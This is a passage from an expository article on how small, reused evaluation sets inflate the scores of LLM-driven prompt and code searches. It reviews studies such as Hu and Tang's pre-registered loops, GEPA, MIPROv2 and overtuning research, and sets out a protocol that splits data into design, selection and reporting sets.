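Blum and Hardt show how, with a procedure that learns nothing about the task. Imagine a competition with n hidden labels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A contestant does the following:

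1. Write k lists of random labels.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. For each instance, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by an amount of order 1/√n. Voting adds up these advantages while the lists' random errors partly cancel, so the combined advantage is about √k times larger, or of order √(k/n).

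With 1,000 lists and 4,000 labels, the final score is about 61% by a normal approximation. The best single list would score only about 52.6%, so combining the lists inflates the score far more than picking the best one. Blum and Hardt ran the procedure with 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard and another 8,000 held back. The leaderboard score improved steadily, while accuracy on the held-back labels stayed close to 50%. The contestant writes all the random lists in advance, so the whole effect comes from one adaptive submission at the end.

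Mania and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why the error can't grow much faster than this. A score on n instances can take only n + 1 values. If a search follows a fixed rule, its next program depends only on the scores so far, so after k − 1 scores there are at most (n + 1)^(k − 1) programs it could submit. The earlier bound works if it covers all of these possible programs instead of just the k that the search submits. The logarithm of their number is about k log n, which replaces the log k in the old error.

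The argument counts only average scores, so the bound doesn't cover a loop that also shows the model which instances failed. With yes-or-no labels, a single list of passes and failures would reveal every label.

### Why ordinary searches usually do less damage

The voting procedure is a worst case because its only purpose is to extract the hidden labels. It also needs a separate answer for each instance, which a contestant who submits lists of labels can easily provide. A scheduling heuristic has to compute its answer from the workload, so it can't reproduce a vote on a particular workload unless its code recognises that workload or combines many earlier programs. Program search can produce either kind of code, especially when agents build ensembles of models, but short heuristics don't usually improve that way.

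Similarity between candidates also gives some protection. Random lists make independent errors, which is ideal for voting, whereas the programs in a search tend to fail on the same instances. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes minor because analysts may use a score only to check whether their latest attempt was well above their previous best. This check would reveal much less than a full record of scores, and their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, restricts analysts to it.

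Experience with large benchmarks supports the milder view. According to Mania and colleagues, researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and for the smaller image benchmark CIFAR-10 found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. But ImageNet's set has 50,000 images. Even without allowing for similarity among classifiers, that is enough to measure about 257,000 fixed classifiers, all to within 1 point, with 95% probability, if each has an accuracy of 75.6%. A search loop may send hundreds of queries to a few dozen instances. When the number of queries k exceeds the number of instances n, the √(k/n) bound is too loose to guarantee anything, and ImageNet's good record is little evidence that such a small set can be reused safely.

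### Drift and lock-in

Over many rounds, greedy acceptance can make a program steadily worse even though every accepted change appears to improve it. Hu and Tang prove this for a deliberately pessimistic case in which every proposal lowers true performance by the same amount, d, and the loop draws fresh data each round. If the loop accepts a proposal with probability a in each round, true performance falls by a × d per round on average.

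For example, suppose each rewrite of the scheduling heuristic lowers its accuracy by 1 point and changes the outcome on 10% of workloads. On 100 fresh workloads, the measured gain has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is positive, and the loop accepts the rewrite, 38% of the time. Over 20 rounds with one rewrite each, the loop will accept seven or eight changes. The logged gains will add up to about 16 points, while true accuracy will fall by about 7.5 points. Testing on 1,000 workloads would cut the acceptance rate to 16%. With 100 workloads and four rewrites per round, the loop would accept a change in 85% of rounds if the errors were independent, so a more intensive search would lower accuracy faster.

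Real proposals aren't all harmful, and a few large improvements can outweigh many small losses. Most loops also reuse their data, so the incumbent keeps the lucky score that got it selected, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Suppose the winner of the 16 heuristics has a measured accuracy of 78% and a true accuracy of 70%. A new heuristic with a true accuracy of 74% would be better, but if its errors are independent of the incumbent's, it has only about an 18% chance of scoring above 78% on the same 100 workloads.

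The same barrier also blocks many harmful changes, so lock-in can protect a loop from drift. The barrier's strength depends on how much a rewrite inherits from the incumbent. A rewrite that keeps most of the incumbent's code may also keep its lucky passes, and then the inflated score hardly blocks it.

Hu and Tang compared fresh and reused data on one task, sorting questions by type, with 64 instances per round and three runs of each kind. With fresh data, the loops accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, and gained 14.4 points on held-out instances. With reused data, they accepted 16 changes, 25% of them harmful, and gained 21.3 points. This fits the idea that reuse makes greedy acceptance more cautious. The fresh-data loops still improved overall instead of drifting downward. The evidence is thin because the difference in harmful changes could be chance, and the fresh-data runs also had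 fewer valid candidates per round.

It is harder to tell whether lock-in blocks real progress. In loops that reused their data, the share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive gain on the 600 held-out instances fell less, from 50% to 16%, which suggests the loops were missing improvements. But nearly all of those late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real improvements.

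## How large the inflation is in measured loops

Three runs of each kind are too few to show how large these errors usually are. The failures shown to the model in those early loops also came from the design set, so a larger set changed the feedback as well as the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* includes a bigger study that avoids both problems. Hu and Tang pre-registered it by writing down the design and five hypotheses before the first run.

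### A pre-registered study

In each loop, a small Qwen language model rewrote its own instructions, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it had got wrong, and it wrote four new versions. The loop scored these versions on a fixed design set. The examples the model had got wrong came from a separate pool of 256 instances, so the size of the design set affected only the evaluation. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on 600 held-out instances.

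Hu and Tang used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They used a model with 7 billion parameters on TREC only. They ran each of the four settings eight times with design sets of 16, 64 and 256 instances. The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

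| Setting | Inflation, 16 instances | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 | Real gain, 16 instances | Real gain, 64 | Real gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final instruction's score on the design set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the design set had 16 instances, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Inflation was smaller with the larger set in 30 of the 32 pairs of runs that shared a random seed. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

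The inflation fell by roughly as much as the selection model predicts. For a single choice on fresh data, a set 16 times as large should cut the inflation by a factor of 4 if the candidates hardly differ, and by a factor of up to 16 if real differences between them dominate. In these loops it fell by a factor of between 4 and 13, although they made many choices on reused data.

The evidence for the other hypotheses was weaker. Hu and Tang expected larger design sets to produce better instructions, and on TREC they did, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points there, so there was little real improvement to find, even with a better evaluation.

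Their earlier runs had also suggested a loop with 16 instances would make the Banking77 instruction worse. The eight new runs ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction on average, which is within the noise, and four of them lost accuracy. But the runs' scores on the design set rose by 12.5 points, so an operator reading the logs would have seen steady progress when there was none. The last two hypotheses, that two stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance, also failed.

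The overstatement builds up early. With 16 instances, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 over the rest. The changes accepted in the first round are the cleanest test of the selection model, because no earlier choice has used the design set. For these 72 changes, the model predicted average overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for the three set sizes, and Hu and Tang measured 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. In individual settings, the prediction was off by as much as 6 points. Later changes had to beat an incumbent chosen on the same instances, and their overstatement was only about half what the model would predict on fresh data, which is consistent with lock-in.

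Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared both in the held-out set and in the pool that supplied the other sets. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out questions in any run, and removing all 12 did not change the conclusions.

When a more capable 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the inflation was still 14 to 22 points with 16 instances, and it again almost disappeared with 256. All the candidates were instructions, however, and a fixed rule marked each answer right or wrong. Agents that succeed on one attempt and fail on the next add another source of noise, which should make the inflation larger.

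### Reported and real gains in prompt optimisers

Much of the real gain in these loops came from replacing a crude starting instruction. Hu and Tang therefore tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and restarted its loop from a competent instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced. This is closer to practice, where people usually try to improve something that already works.

They also tested two published prompt optimisers, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the prompts. GEPA evolves a pool of prompts. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of candidate instructions, then uses the scores so far to decide which to try next. In both optimisers, the design set is called a validation set.

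In the table, the reported gain is the improvement over the starting prompt on the design set, and the real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out instances. The figures are averages over eight runs for the loop and five for each optimiser.

| Search and task | Reported gain, 16 instances | Real gain, 16 instances | Reported gain, 256 instances | Real gain, 256 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
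| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
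| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 instances, GEPA reported twice the real gain on TREC, and a gain of almost 19 points on Banking77 when the real gain was about 1. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of the problems, GEPA reported an improvement for a prompt that was slightly worse. With 256 instances, the reported and real gains were never more than 3 points apart.

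These are the optimisers' internal scores, which a user sees while the search runs. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so inflation in these scores does not cast doubt on its published gains.

The evidence for the restarted loop is weaker than it looks in the table. Hu and Tang planned four runs of each kind and added four more after seeing the results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The added runs had results in the same direction as the planned ones.

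MIPROv2's results on TREC show why inflation and overstatement need separate names. With 16 instances, the final prompt's average score almost matched its true accuracy, so the inflation was close to zero. The gain was still overstated by 5.5 points because the starting prompt had scored below its true accuracy. On one of the 16-instance sets, it scored 30 points below its held-out accuracy. An operator who checks only the final score can miss an error in the baseline.

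Very small sets also produce ties. In three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 instances, six to nine candidates shared the best score. MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

### Why a small set can still find good programs

GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 instances as with 256, even though the scores from 16 were far less accurate. This is because Hu and Tang gave every GEPA run the same number of evaluations, where one evaluation means running one prompt on one instance. Scoring a candidate on a small set uses fewer evaluations, which leaves more for search. After 1,000 evaluations, the runs with 256 instances had found only three candidates and had made about a tenth as many revision requests to the writing model as the runs with 16.

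The formulas from the previous section show how the two effects can cancel. Suppose the operator can run at most 1,600 evaluations of scheduling heuristics. The heuristics pass 50% of workloads on average, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their measurement errors are independent.

| How the operator spends 1,600 evaluations | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
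|---|---|---|
| 100 heuristics on 16 workloads each | 34 points | 4.7 points |
| 16 heuristics on 100 workloads each | 12.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 4 heuristics on 400 workloads each | 5.8 points | 4.6 points |

The first and last plans find equally good heuristics, but the first overstates the winner's lead about sevenfold. The middle plan does best because it has enough candidates to include a good one and enough data to identify it.

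A longer GEPA experiment gave a similar result. After 2,250 evaluations, the pool held 91 prompts in the runs with 16 instances and nine in those with 256. On TREC, the reported gains were 45.0 points with 16 instances and 17.0 with 256, while the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0. On Banking77, the runs with 16 instances were 2.8 points ahead, a difference that chance could explain. The smaller set saved only evaluations, because its runs made over ten times as many calls to the large writing model.

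MIPROv2, by contrast, tried the same list of instructions whatever the size of the set, so a small set did not let it search more. The larger set doubled its real gain on TREC, with an advantage in all five runs. The rewriting loops also had a fixed number of rounds, so their better results with 256 instances on TREC took 16 times as much evaluation. A larger design set helps most when the number of candidates is fixed. If the total amount of evaluation is fixed instead, a small set can guide the search well enough, provided that nobody publishes the scores from that set.

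### Overtuning in machine learning

The same problem arises in hyperparameter optimisation, which tunes the settings chosen before a model is trained, such as its learning rate. The tuner tries many configurations and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reviews earlier work on excessive tuning. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot showed with synthetic data that validation performance can keep improving while test performance gets worse, though their evidence from real data was more limited.

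Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. This is the accuracy the search lost by replacing a better version with a worse one that looked better. Suppose the operator's incumbent has a measured accuracy of 76% and a true accuracy of 72%, and the loop replaces it with a heuristic whose measured accuracy is 78% and true accuracy is 70%. The inflation is now 8 points, but the overtuning is 2 points. A search can have large inflation and no overtuning if each new incumbent is truly better than the last.

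To compare tasks, the paper uses relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest true improvement that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. If the operator's first heuristic was 64% accurate, the best improvement was 8 points, and overtuning of 2 points gives a relative overtuning of 2/8, or 0.25. A value of 1 means the search lost everything it had gained, and a higher value means it ended below its starting point.

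They then reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and 10% had a value above 1, which they call severe. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001 on the test set. The omission matters because some of those runs may have started with their best configuration and then moved to a worse one. Overtuning varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while two had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%.

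One of the collections systematically varied the conditions across 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, reduced the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. The learning algorithm mattered even more, with odds five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear method.

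Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two adaptive optimisers, which choose each configuration using earlier scores. The adaptive optimisers overtuned slightly more often, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Adaptive reuse therefore did little extra harm here, consistent with the previous section's milder view of ordinary searches.

Prompt search also accepts changes that lower held-out accuracy. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered greedy loops, this was true of 19 of the 69 changes (28%) accepted with 16 instances and 49 of the 150 (33%) accepted with 256. Many of the changes accepted with 256 instances were probably so small that it is hard to tell whether they helped or hurt. Changes that lowered accuracy by at least one standard error, or 1.8 points, made up 19% of those accepted with 16 instances and 11% of those accepted with 256.

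### Search scores and held-out scores for evolved code

The failures described earlier, such as Gallego's GPU kernels, show that evolved code can overfit, but counts of failures don't give the average size of the error. Kitharidis and colleagues measured it for programs that prepare tables of data and make predictions from them. In 611 runs whose first program worked, they compared that program with the final one, both on the validation data that guided the search and on the official test folds. The median gain was 3.21 points on the validation data and 2.95 on the test folds. The final program was better in 609 runs on the validation data and in 586 on the test folds.

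An overstatement of about a quarter of a point is much smaller than those in the prompt loops. Each search tried only 100 programs and averaged every score over ten splits of datasets of 100 to almost five million rows. The comparison is consistent with larger datasets giving smaller errors, but it can't show whether code overfits less than prompts do, because nobody repeated the search with 16 rows.

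The test design may also hide part of the gap. In ten-fold cross-validation, every row is test data once and training data nine times. Kitharidis and colleagues took their validation rows from each fold's training data and chose one program by its average over all ten folds. If the validation rows are a random fifth of the training data each time, about 87% of the test rows also helped to choose the program through some other fold. The test folds are therefore not strictly a reporting set, and the true overstatement may be somewhat larger.

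Two other studies of evolved code tested their programs on new data but did not measure the inflation. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) evolved controllers that divide a 5G network's capacity among its services. The search started from their handwritten rule and raised the average score from 0.541 to 0.617 on the 16 simulated traces that guided it. On 200 unseen traces, the evolved controllers scored 0.677 and the rule scored 0.613. The held-out scores are higher because the search score is the worst result over 16 traces, while the held-out score is the mean over 200. The difference between the two scores therefore does not measure inflation, but the improvement over the rule did carry over to new traces from the same simulator.

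In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) evolved programs that use data to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a job training scheme. They ran the search on some simulated versions of each dataset, froze the best program, and scored it once on versions the search had not used. Their main results are all held-out scores, which is good practice but leaves no search scores to compare them with.

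Selection can still bias results at the last step. Wang and colleagues ran 12 searches per dataset with different models and settings, and their headline figures are for the final program with the lowest held-out error. On a health policy benchmark, that program's error was 14.4, compared with 23.4 for a standard method. Across the 12 programs, the median error was 18.8 and the mean was 22.6. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the settings, but 14.4 is the best of 12 scores on the reporting data and is probably too optimistic. The choice of program mattered much less on a benchmark about premature infants, where the lowest error was 1.22 and the average was 1.39, both far below the 2.41 of the strongest standard method.

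## Dividing the data and freezing the choice

The lowest of 12 held-out errors is too optimistic because someone picked it after seeing the other 11. An operator can avoid this bias without a statistical correction by splitting the data before the search and making every choice before looking at the data used for the published score.

### The protocol

1. Before the search starts, divide the data into a design set, a selection set and a reporting set. Keep related instances together, so that all the workloads from one user, site, time period or problem family are in the same set.
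2. Run the search on the design set. The loop can reuse its scores and examples without limit.
3. Stop the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates, the rule for choosing among them, and the evaluator.
4. Score each shortlisted candidate once on the selection set, and apply the rule.
5. Freeze the winner.
6. Open the reporting set and score the winner on it once, along with any baseline for comparison.
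7. Publish the result, whatever it shows.

Freezing covers the candidate program, the evaluator and the selection rule. If the candidate calls a language model, it includes the model version, prompts and sampling settings. The evaluator includes the metric, the time limit, the software libraries and the treatment of crashes. The selection rule must also include a way to break ties, which are common on small sets.

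| When | What the operator fixes | What the operator records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | the three sets | the set each instance belongs to, and the random seed of the split |
| Before opening the selection set | the shortlist, selection rule and evaluator | a hash of each candidate and of the evaluator, model and library versions, seeds, and the written rule |
| Before opening the reporting set | the winner, the baseline and the crash rule | their hashes and the date |
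| Throughout | who and what can read each set | an access log with the time, data set, program hash and score |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes the hash. Readers can use it to check that the published program is the one the operator froze. Kitharidis and colleagues checked all 1,020 final programs from their searches this way, and each hash matched the stored record of the candidate. The access log gives readers evidence that the operator opened the reporting set only once.

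### An honest number and a better program

An unbiased estimate of the winner's performance requires only an independent reporting set that the operator doesn't use until the winner is fixed. This holds whether the operator chose the winner by its design score, by its selection score or at random. A separate selection set helps the operator choose a better program, because fresh instances help to show which of the leading candidates are good. But the winner's selection score is still inflated, because it is the highest of several.

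Suppose the cluster operator splits the 1,000 workloads 600/200/200. The standard errors below are for a heuristic with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Set | Workloads | Standard error | Bias in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 600 | 1.9 points | too high by an unknown amount |
| Selection | 200 | 3.2 points | too high, by about 1.5 points in the example below |
| Reporting | 200 | 3.2 points | none |

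The design score has the smallest standard error but is the least trustworthy of the three.

The 1.5 points come from the selection model described earlier, assuming a shortlist of ten heuristics whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two of which disagree on about 10% of workloads. With a selection set of 200 workloads, each heuristic has an individual error of 1.6 points. The winner should lead the shortlist's average by 3.9 points, of which 1.5 are luck and 2.4 are a real advantage over a random pick from the shortlist. The advantage over the top design scorer is smaller, because the design scores still contain some information.

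Averaging the selection and reporting scores would bring back half of the inflation, even though the estimate would then use 400 workloads.

### Designs with two sets and with three

Many studies have no separate selection set. Li and colleagues, for example, rank 48 candidates on validation data, freeze the best one and then open a disjoint test set. They also rank the original handcrafted program, and the search returns it if no candidate ranks higher. This two-set design gives honest scores, but it can lead to a bad choice of program. In one experiment, they evolved code to help a solver with problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, ranking candidates on 40 validation instances per type of problem. For combinatorial auctions, the program written by GPT-5.5 outranked the handcrafted one on validation data but did much worse on test data. It left a gap of 1.023% between the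 solver's solution and the best one known, compared with 0.423% for the handcrafted program. A separate selection set might have prevented this choice.

Li and colleagues published that result in full. But when they summarise these experiments, they compare the handcrafted program with the better of two evolved programs for each type of problem, which means choosing a program by its test scores. For their other tasks, they report the median over four language models, which avoids that choice.

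A third set isn't always worthwhile. The searches by Kitharidis and colleagues also used two sets, and the overstatement was only about a quarter of a point, so a selection set would have corrected little.

In *Try Before You Evolve*, Huang, Feng and Wu (2026) split the data by user rather than by instance. They evolve the training code of recommender systems, which rank products or songs by how likely a user is to choose them next. Their software assigns 40% of users to a probe group, 40% to a select group and 20% to an audit group. In each of five rounds, a language model proposes three edits, and each edited recommender gets a short training run. Accuracy on probe users determines which edit gets a full training run, and the fully trained version's accuracy on select users determines whether it replaces the incumbent. Huang and colleagues use the test data only once, after the search.

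The select users are a second design set rather than a selection set, because they influence a decision in every round and later edits build on the result. Separating them from the probe users is still useful. The software uses the probe users for every short trial and repeatedly during full training, while the select users affect only one yes-or-no decision per round, so a whole search can reveal at most five bits about them. AIRA2 comes closer to the protocol, because its third set is not used until the search ends.

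The test data consist of a later interaction by the same users, including those in the probe and select groups. Test accuracy therefore indicates how well the recommender will serve existing users, but not new ones. Huang and colleagues did not use the audit group, which has about 44,600 members in their largest dataset. Comparing test accuracy on this group with test accuracy on the probe and select groups would show whether the search had overfitted to the users whose data guided it.

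Software can enforce much of the protocol. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents on seven machine learning competitions. The benchmark's software saves a snapshot after every change an agent makes, then runs only the snapshot with the best development score on the hidden test set. The agents can edit only the folder that holds their method, and they can't see the test files. Where the official test set was unavailable, Zhang and colleagues made a new one by splitting the development data. They also scored the top human solution on the same instances if they could reproduce it.

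Zhang and colleagues then ran eight trials per agent and reported the best attempt. The protocol is intact if they chose that attempt by development score, but choosing it by test score would reintroduce the bias. If the eight attempts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest test score would be about 1.4 standard errors too high on average.

### A holdout score in the headline

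A holdout set does not guarantee an honest headline result. Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026), in *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, evolved the code around small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model stays fixed while the search edits the prompt, the limit on answer length and the code that tidies up answers. Twelve runs cover three models and four benchmarks of questions about charts. In each run, the search uses one group of questions, the training window, to rank candidates and collect examples of failures. The software uses a separate group, the holdout window, to choose which candidate to save over 25 generations.

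The holdout scores don't influence later proposals, so the holdout window is in effect a selection set. In the one run for which Dubey and colleagues give sizes, it has only 26 questions of the type that drives the search, compared with 102 in the training window. In a log excerpt from the paper, the software replaces a program that scored 57.7% on the holdout window with one that scored 61.5%, a difference of one question.

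The headline result is a rise in average accuracy from 16.6% to 41.3%. Dubey and colleagues calculate it on the full set of such questions in each benchmark, which includes both windows, and not on a separate third set. The full set may contain no questions from outside the windows. In the run with published sizes, the two windows together have 128 questions of the type that drives the search and 64 of another type, or 192 in total. Each of the 24 accuracies behind the headline result matches a whole number of correct answers out of 128 or 192.

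Most of the improvement is probably real. The starting programs often failed because the model wrote long sentences where the benchmark required a short answer. Luck in selection can't explain one run's rise from 1.0% to 47.4%, but it could explain the two smallest gains, of 2.3 and 2.6 points, or about three and five questions. The finding that all 12 runs improved is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search chose each final program using questions that also count toward the headline score.

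The largest gain is also uncertain because two tables report different accuracies for the starting program on the same model and benchmark, 0.5% in one and 38.3% in the other. The gain is 55 points by the first figure and about 20 by the second. Scoring the starting and final programs on questions from outside both windows would resolve both problems.

### Splitting by the right unit

Random splitting works only if the instances are independent. Suppose the operator's 200 reporting workloads come from 20 users with ten workloads each. Workloads from one user tend to be similar, so a heuristic that passes one is more likely to pass the others. If the correlation between results for the same user is ρ and each user has m workloads, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

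1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.2 and m = 10, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error rises from 3.2 points to 5.4. The 200 workloads give about as much information as 71 independent ones. If the same users also appear in the design set, the score may overestimate performance for new users, because the heuristic may have adapted to habits that new users don't share.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on what the operator wants to claim. Wang and colleagues split their data by replicate, meaning one complete simulated dataset. In one benchmark, all the replicates describe the same 4,802 real people and differ only in the simulated treatments and outcomes, which come from five simulation processes. Good scores on held-out replicates therefore show that a program works on new draws from these processes. To claim that it works on a new process, the operator would have to keep at least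 one process entirely out of the search.

When the program will run on future data, the reporting set should come from a later period than the design set. Anything computed from the data, such as a list of known items, should use only the earlier period. In two of their three datasets, Huang and colleagues hold out each user's last interaction for testing and the one before it for validation. They build the list of items from training interactions alone, and a held-out item missing from the list counts as a failure. Because the cut-off date differs between users, some of one user's training data may be newer than another user's test data. A single cut-off date for everyone would match deployment more closely.

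New data can also come from live use. In *RecHarness*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) used only validation scores to guide their search for better recommenders, then evaluated on the test set once. They then ran a seven-day experiment on a short-video advertising platform, where an evolved version raised revenue by 0.534%. The search could not have overfitted to that week's traffic, which did not exist when the search ran. However, one week may not represent the rest of the year.

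### How large the reporting set should be

Operators usually want to know whether the winner beats a baseline, and by how much. They should run both programs on the same instances and calculate the difference in score on each one. If v is the variance of these differences, the standard error (SE) of the average difference is √(v/n). The number of instances needed for a given standard error is therefore

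n = v / SE²

For pass-or-fail scores, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. If the programs are about equally accurate, v is roughly the share of instances on which they disagree. With v = 0.1, a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.1/0.01² = 1,000 instances.

| Comparison | SE of 1 point | SE of 2 points | SE of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instances, 5% disagreement | 500 | 125 | 56 |
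| Same instances, 10% disagreement | 1,000 | 250 | 112 |
| Same instances, 20% disagreement | 2,000 | 500 | 223 |
| Separate instances, 70% accuracy each | 4,200 per program | 1,050 per program | 467 per program |

The true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10% disagreement on the operator's 200 reporting workloads, that is 6.3 points. Detecting a gain of 3 points with the same reliability would take about 870 workloads. The operator can check whether the reporting set is large enough before the search ends by comparing the baseline with an early candidate on the design set to estimate v.

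Detecting a small gain requires a very large test set. Huang and colleagues compared their method with its strongest rival on 9,716 test users, giving each method one hour of computing time. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, their method led by 0.0050, with a 99.8% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0101. With 200 users, the standard error would have been about 0.011, more than twice the gain. The interval accounts only for the choice of test users, not for how much the result would change if they repeated the search.

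Data reserved for reporting can't guide the search, but the loss is often modest. If the operator moves 100 workloads from the design set to the reporting set, the standard error of a design score rises from 1.9 to 2.0 points, and the standard error of the reporting score falls from 3.2 to 2.6. Reporting instances also take less compute, because only the winner and the baseline run on them, while nearly every candidate has to run on the design instances.

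Wang and colleagues used a 20:80 split for their main analysis, with the smaller part guiding the search, and repeated the searches with a 50:50 split as a check. On the health policy benchmark, the 20:80 split left 30 replicates for the search and 120 for reporting, while the 50:50 split left 75 for each. Fully evaluating all 100 candidates in a search would take 3,000 replicate evaluations under the 20:80 split and 7,500 under the 50:50 split.

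On the premature infant benchmark, only five replicates guided the main searches, and 20 were reserved for reporting. All 12 final programs still had a lower held-out error than the best standard method. Each replicate is a whole dataset, so five replicates contain far more information than five pass-or-fail questions. On the health policy benchmark, 30 replicates guided each search, but only half of the final programs beat the standard method.

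A 20:80 split makes sense when a simulator can supply as much data as needed and computing time is the main limit. When labels are scarce, the design set usually needs a larger share, because a search with too little data may find nothing worth reporting.

### When data are scarce

If the operator had only 100 labelled workloads, a 60/20/20 split would leave 20 for reporting and a standard error of 10 points. Nested resampling allows all 100 to be used for reporting. The operator divides the workloads into five groups of 20, runs the whole search, including the final choice, on four groups, and scores the winner once on the fifth. The operator repeats this with each group held out in turn, then averages all 100 scores. If the scores were independent, the standard error would be about 4.6 points. The five searches share most of their data, so the true uncertainty is harder to calculate.

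The result estimates how well the search procedure works, because the five searches may return five different programs. To get one program to deploy, the operator can run the procedure again on all 100 workloads and publish the nested score as a forecast of that program's performance. The forecast may be slightly pessimistic, since the last search uses more data. This takes six searches instead of one.

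Ordinary cross-validation can't replace nested resampling here. It works for a model that relearns its parameters in each fold, but a finished scheduling heuristic has nothing to relearn, so cross-validating it just averages its score over data that may already have shaped its code.

The programs evolved by Kitharidis and colleagues train a model in each fold, so the model's parameters never depend on that fold's test rows. However, the code itself depends on most of those rows, because the search chose it using scores from other folds that included them. Full nesting would require a separate search for each fold. With one validation split per search, ten searches of 100 candidates would train 1,000 models, the same number as the original design. But they would make ten times as many calls to the language model, and each candidate's score would be much noisier because it came from one split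 instead of ten.

Searches that use language models can also break the nesting through their saved records. Many keep an archive of programs or written notes on what has worked. The recommender search by Ling and colleagues, for example, keeps a text summary of successful edits, failures and their causes. If the operator carried an archive or notes from one nested search to the next, the next search would start with lessons from workloads it is supposed to treat as unseen, so each search must start with an empty archive and no notes.

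### Refitting and crashes

Some programs train a model, and their developers want the model to learn from as much data as possible. Once Kitharidis and colleagues have chosen a pipeline, they refit it on each fold's full training data, including the validation rows, before scoring it on the test rows. The refit itself is sound because it uses no test rows from that fold. After publication, the operator can also refit the frozen program on all the data, including the reporting set. The published score still belongs to the earlier version, and no data remain to check the new one. More data usually help, so the old score is a reasonable forecast unless training is unstable. But running the search again on all the data produces a new program that the old score doesn't describe.

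The operator needs to decide how to score crashes before opening the reporting set. Kitharidis and colleagues give a final program the worst possible score if it fails on the official test data. Leaving failures out would inflate the scores of programs that break on difficult instances. If a heuristic passes 140 of 200 workloads and crashes on six of the others, its accuracy is 70% with the crashes counted as failures and about 72% with them left out.

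Handling missing results differently can also change a ranking. TabPFN v2.5, a pretrained model for tables of data, produced valid results on only 45 of the 68 tasks in the study by Kitharidis and colleagues. Its average rank on those 45 was 4.19, ahead of their best system at 4.71. When they counted all 68 tasks and penalised missing results, TabPFN v2.5 fell to 6.10, while their system improved to 4.50. They publish both comparisons because users with small tables may care only about the first.

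If a run fails for a reason outside the program, such as a power cut or a full disk, the operator can run the same frozen program again and record both attempts in the access log. If the crash comes from a bug in the program, fixing it creates a new program. The operator should publish the original failure and label the repaired version's score as a later result.

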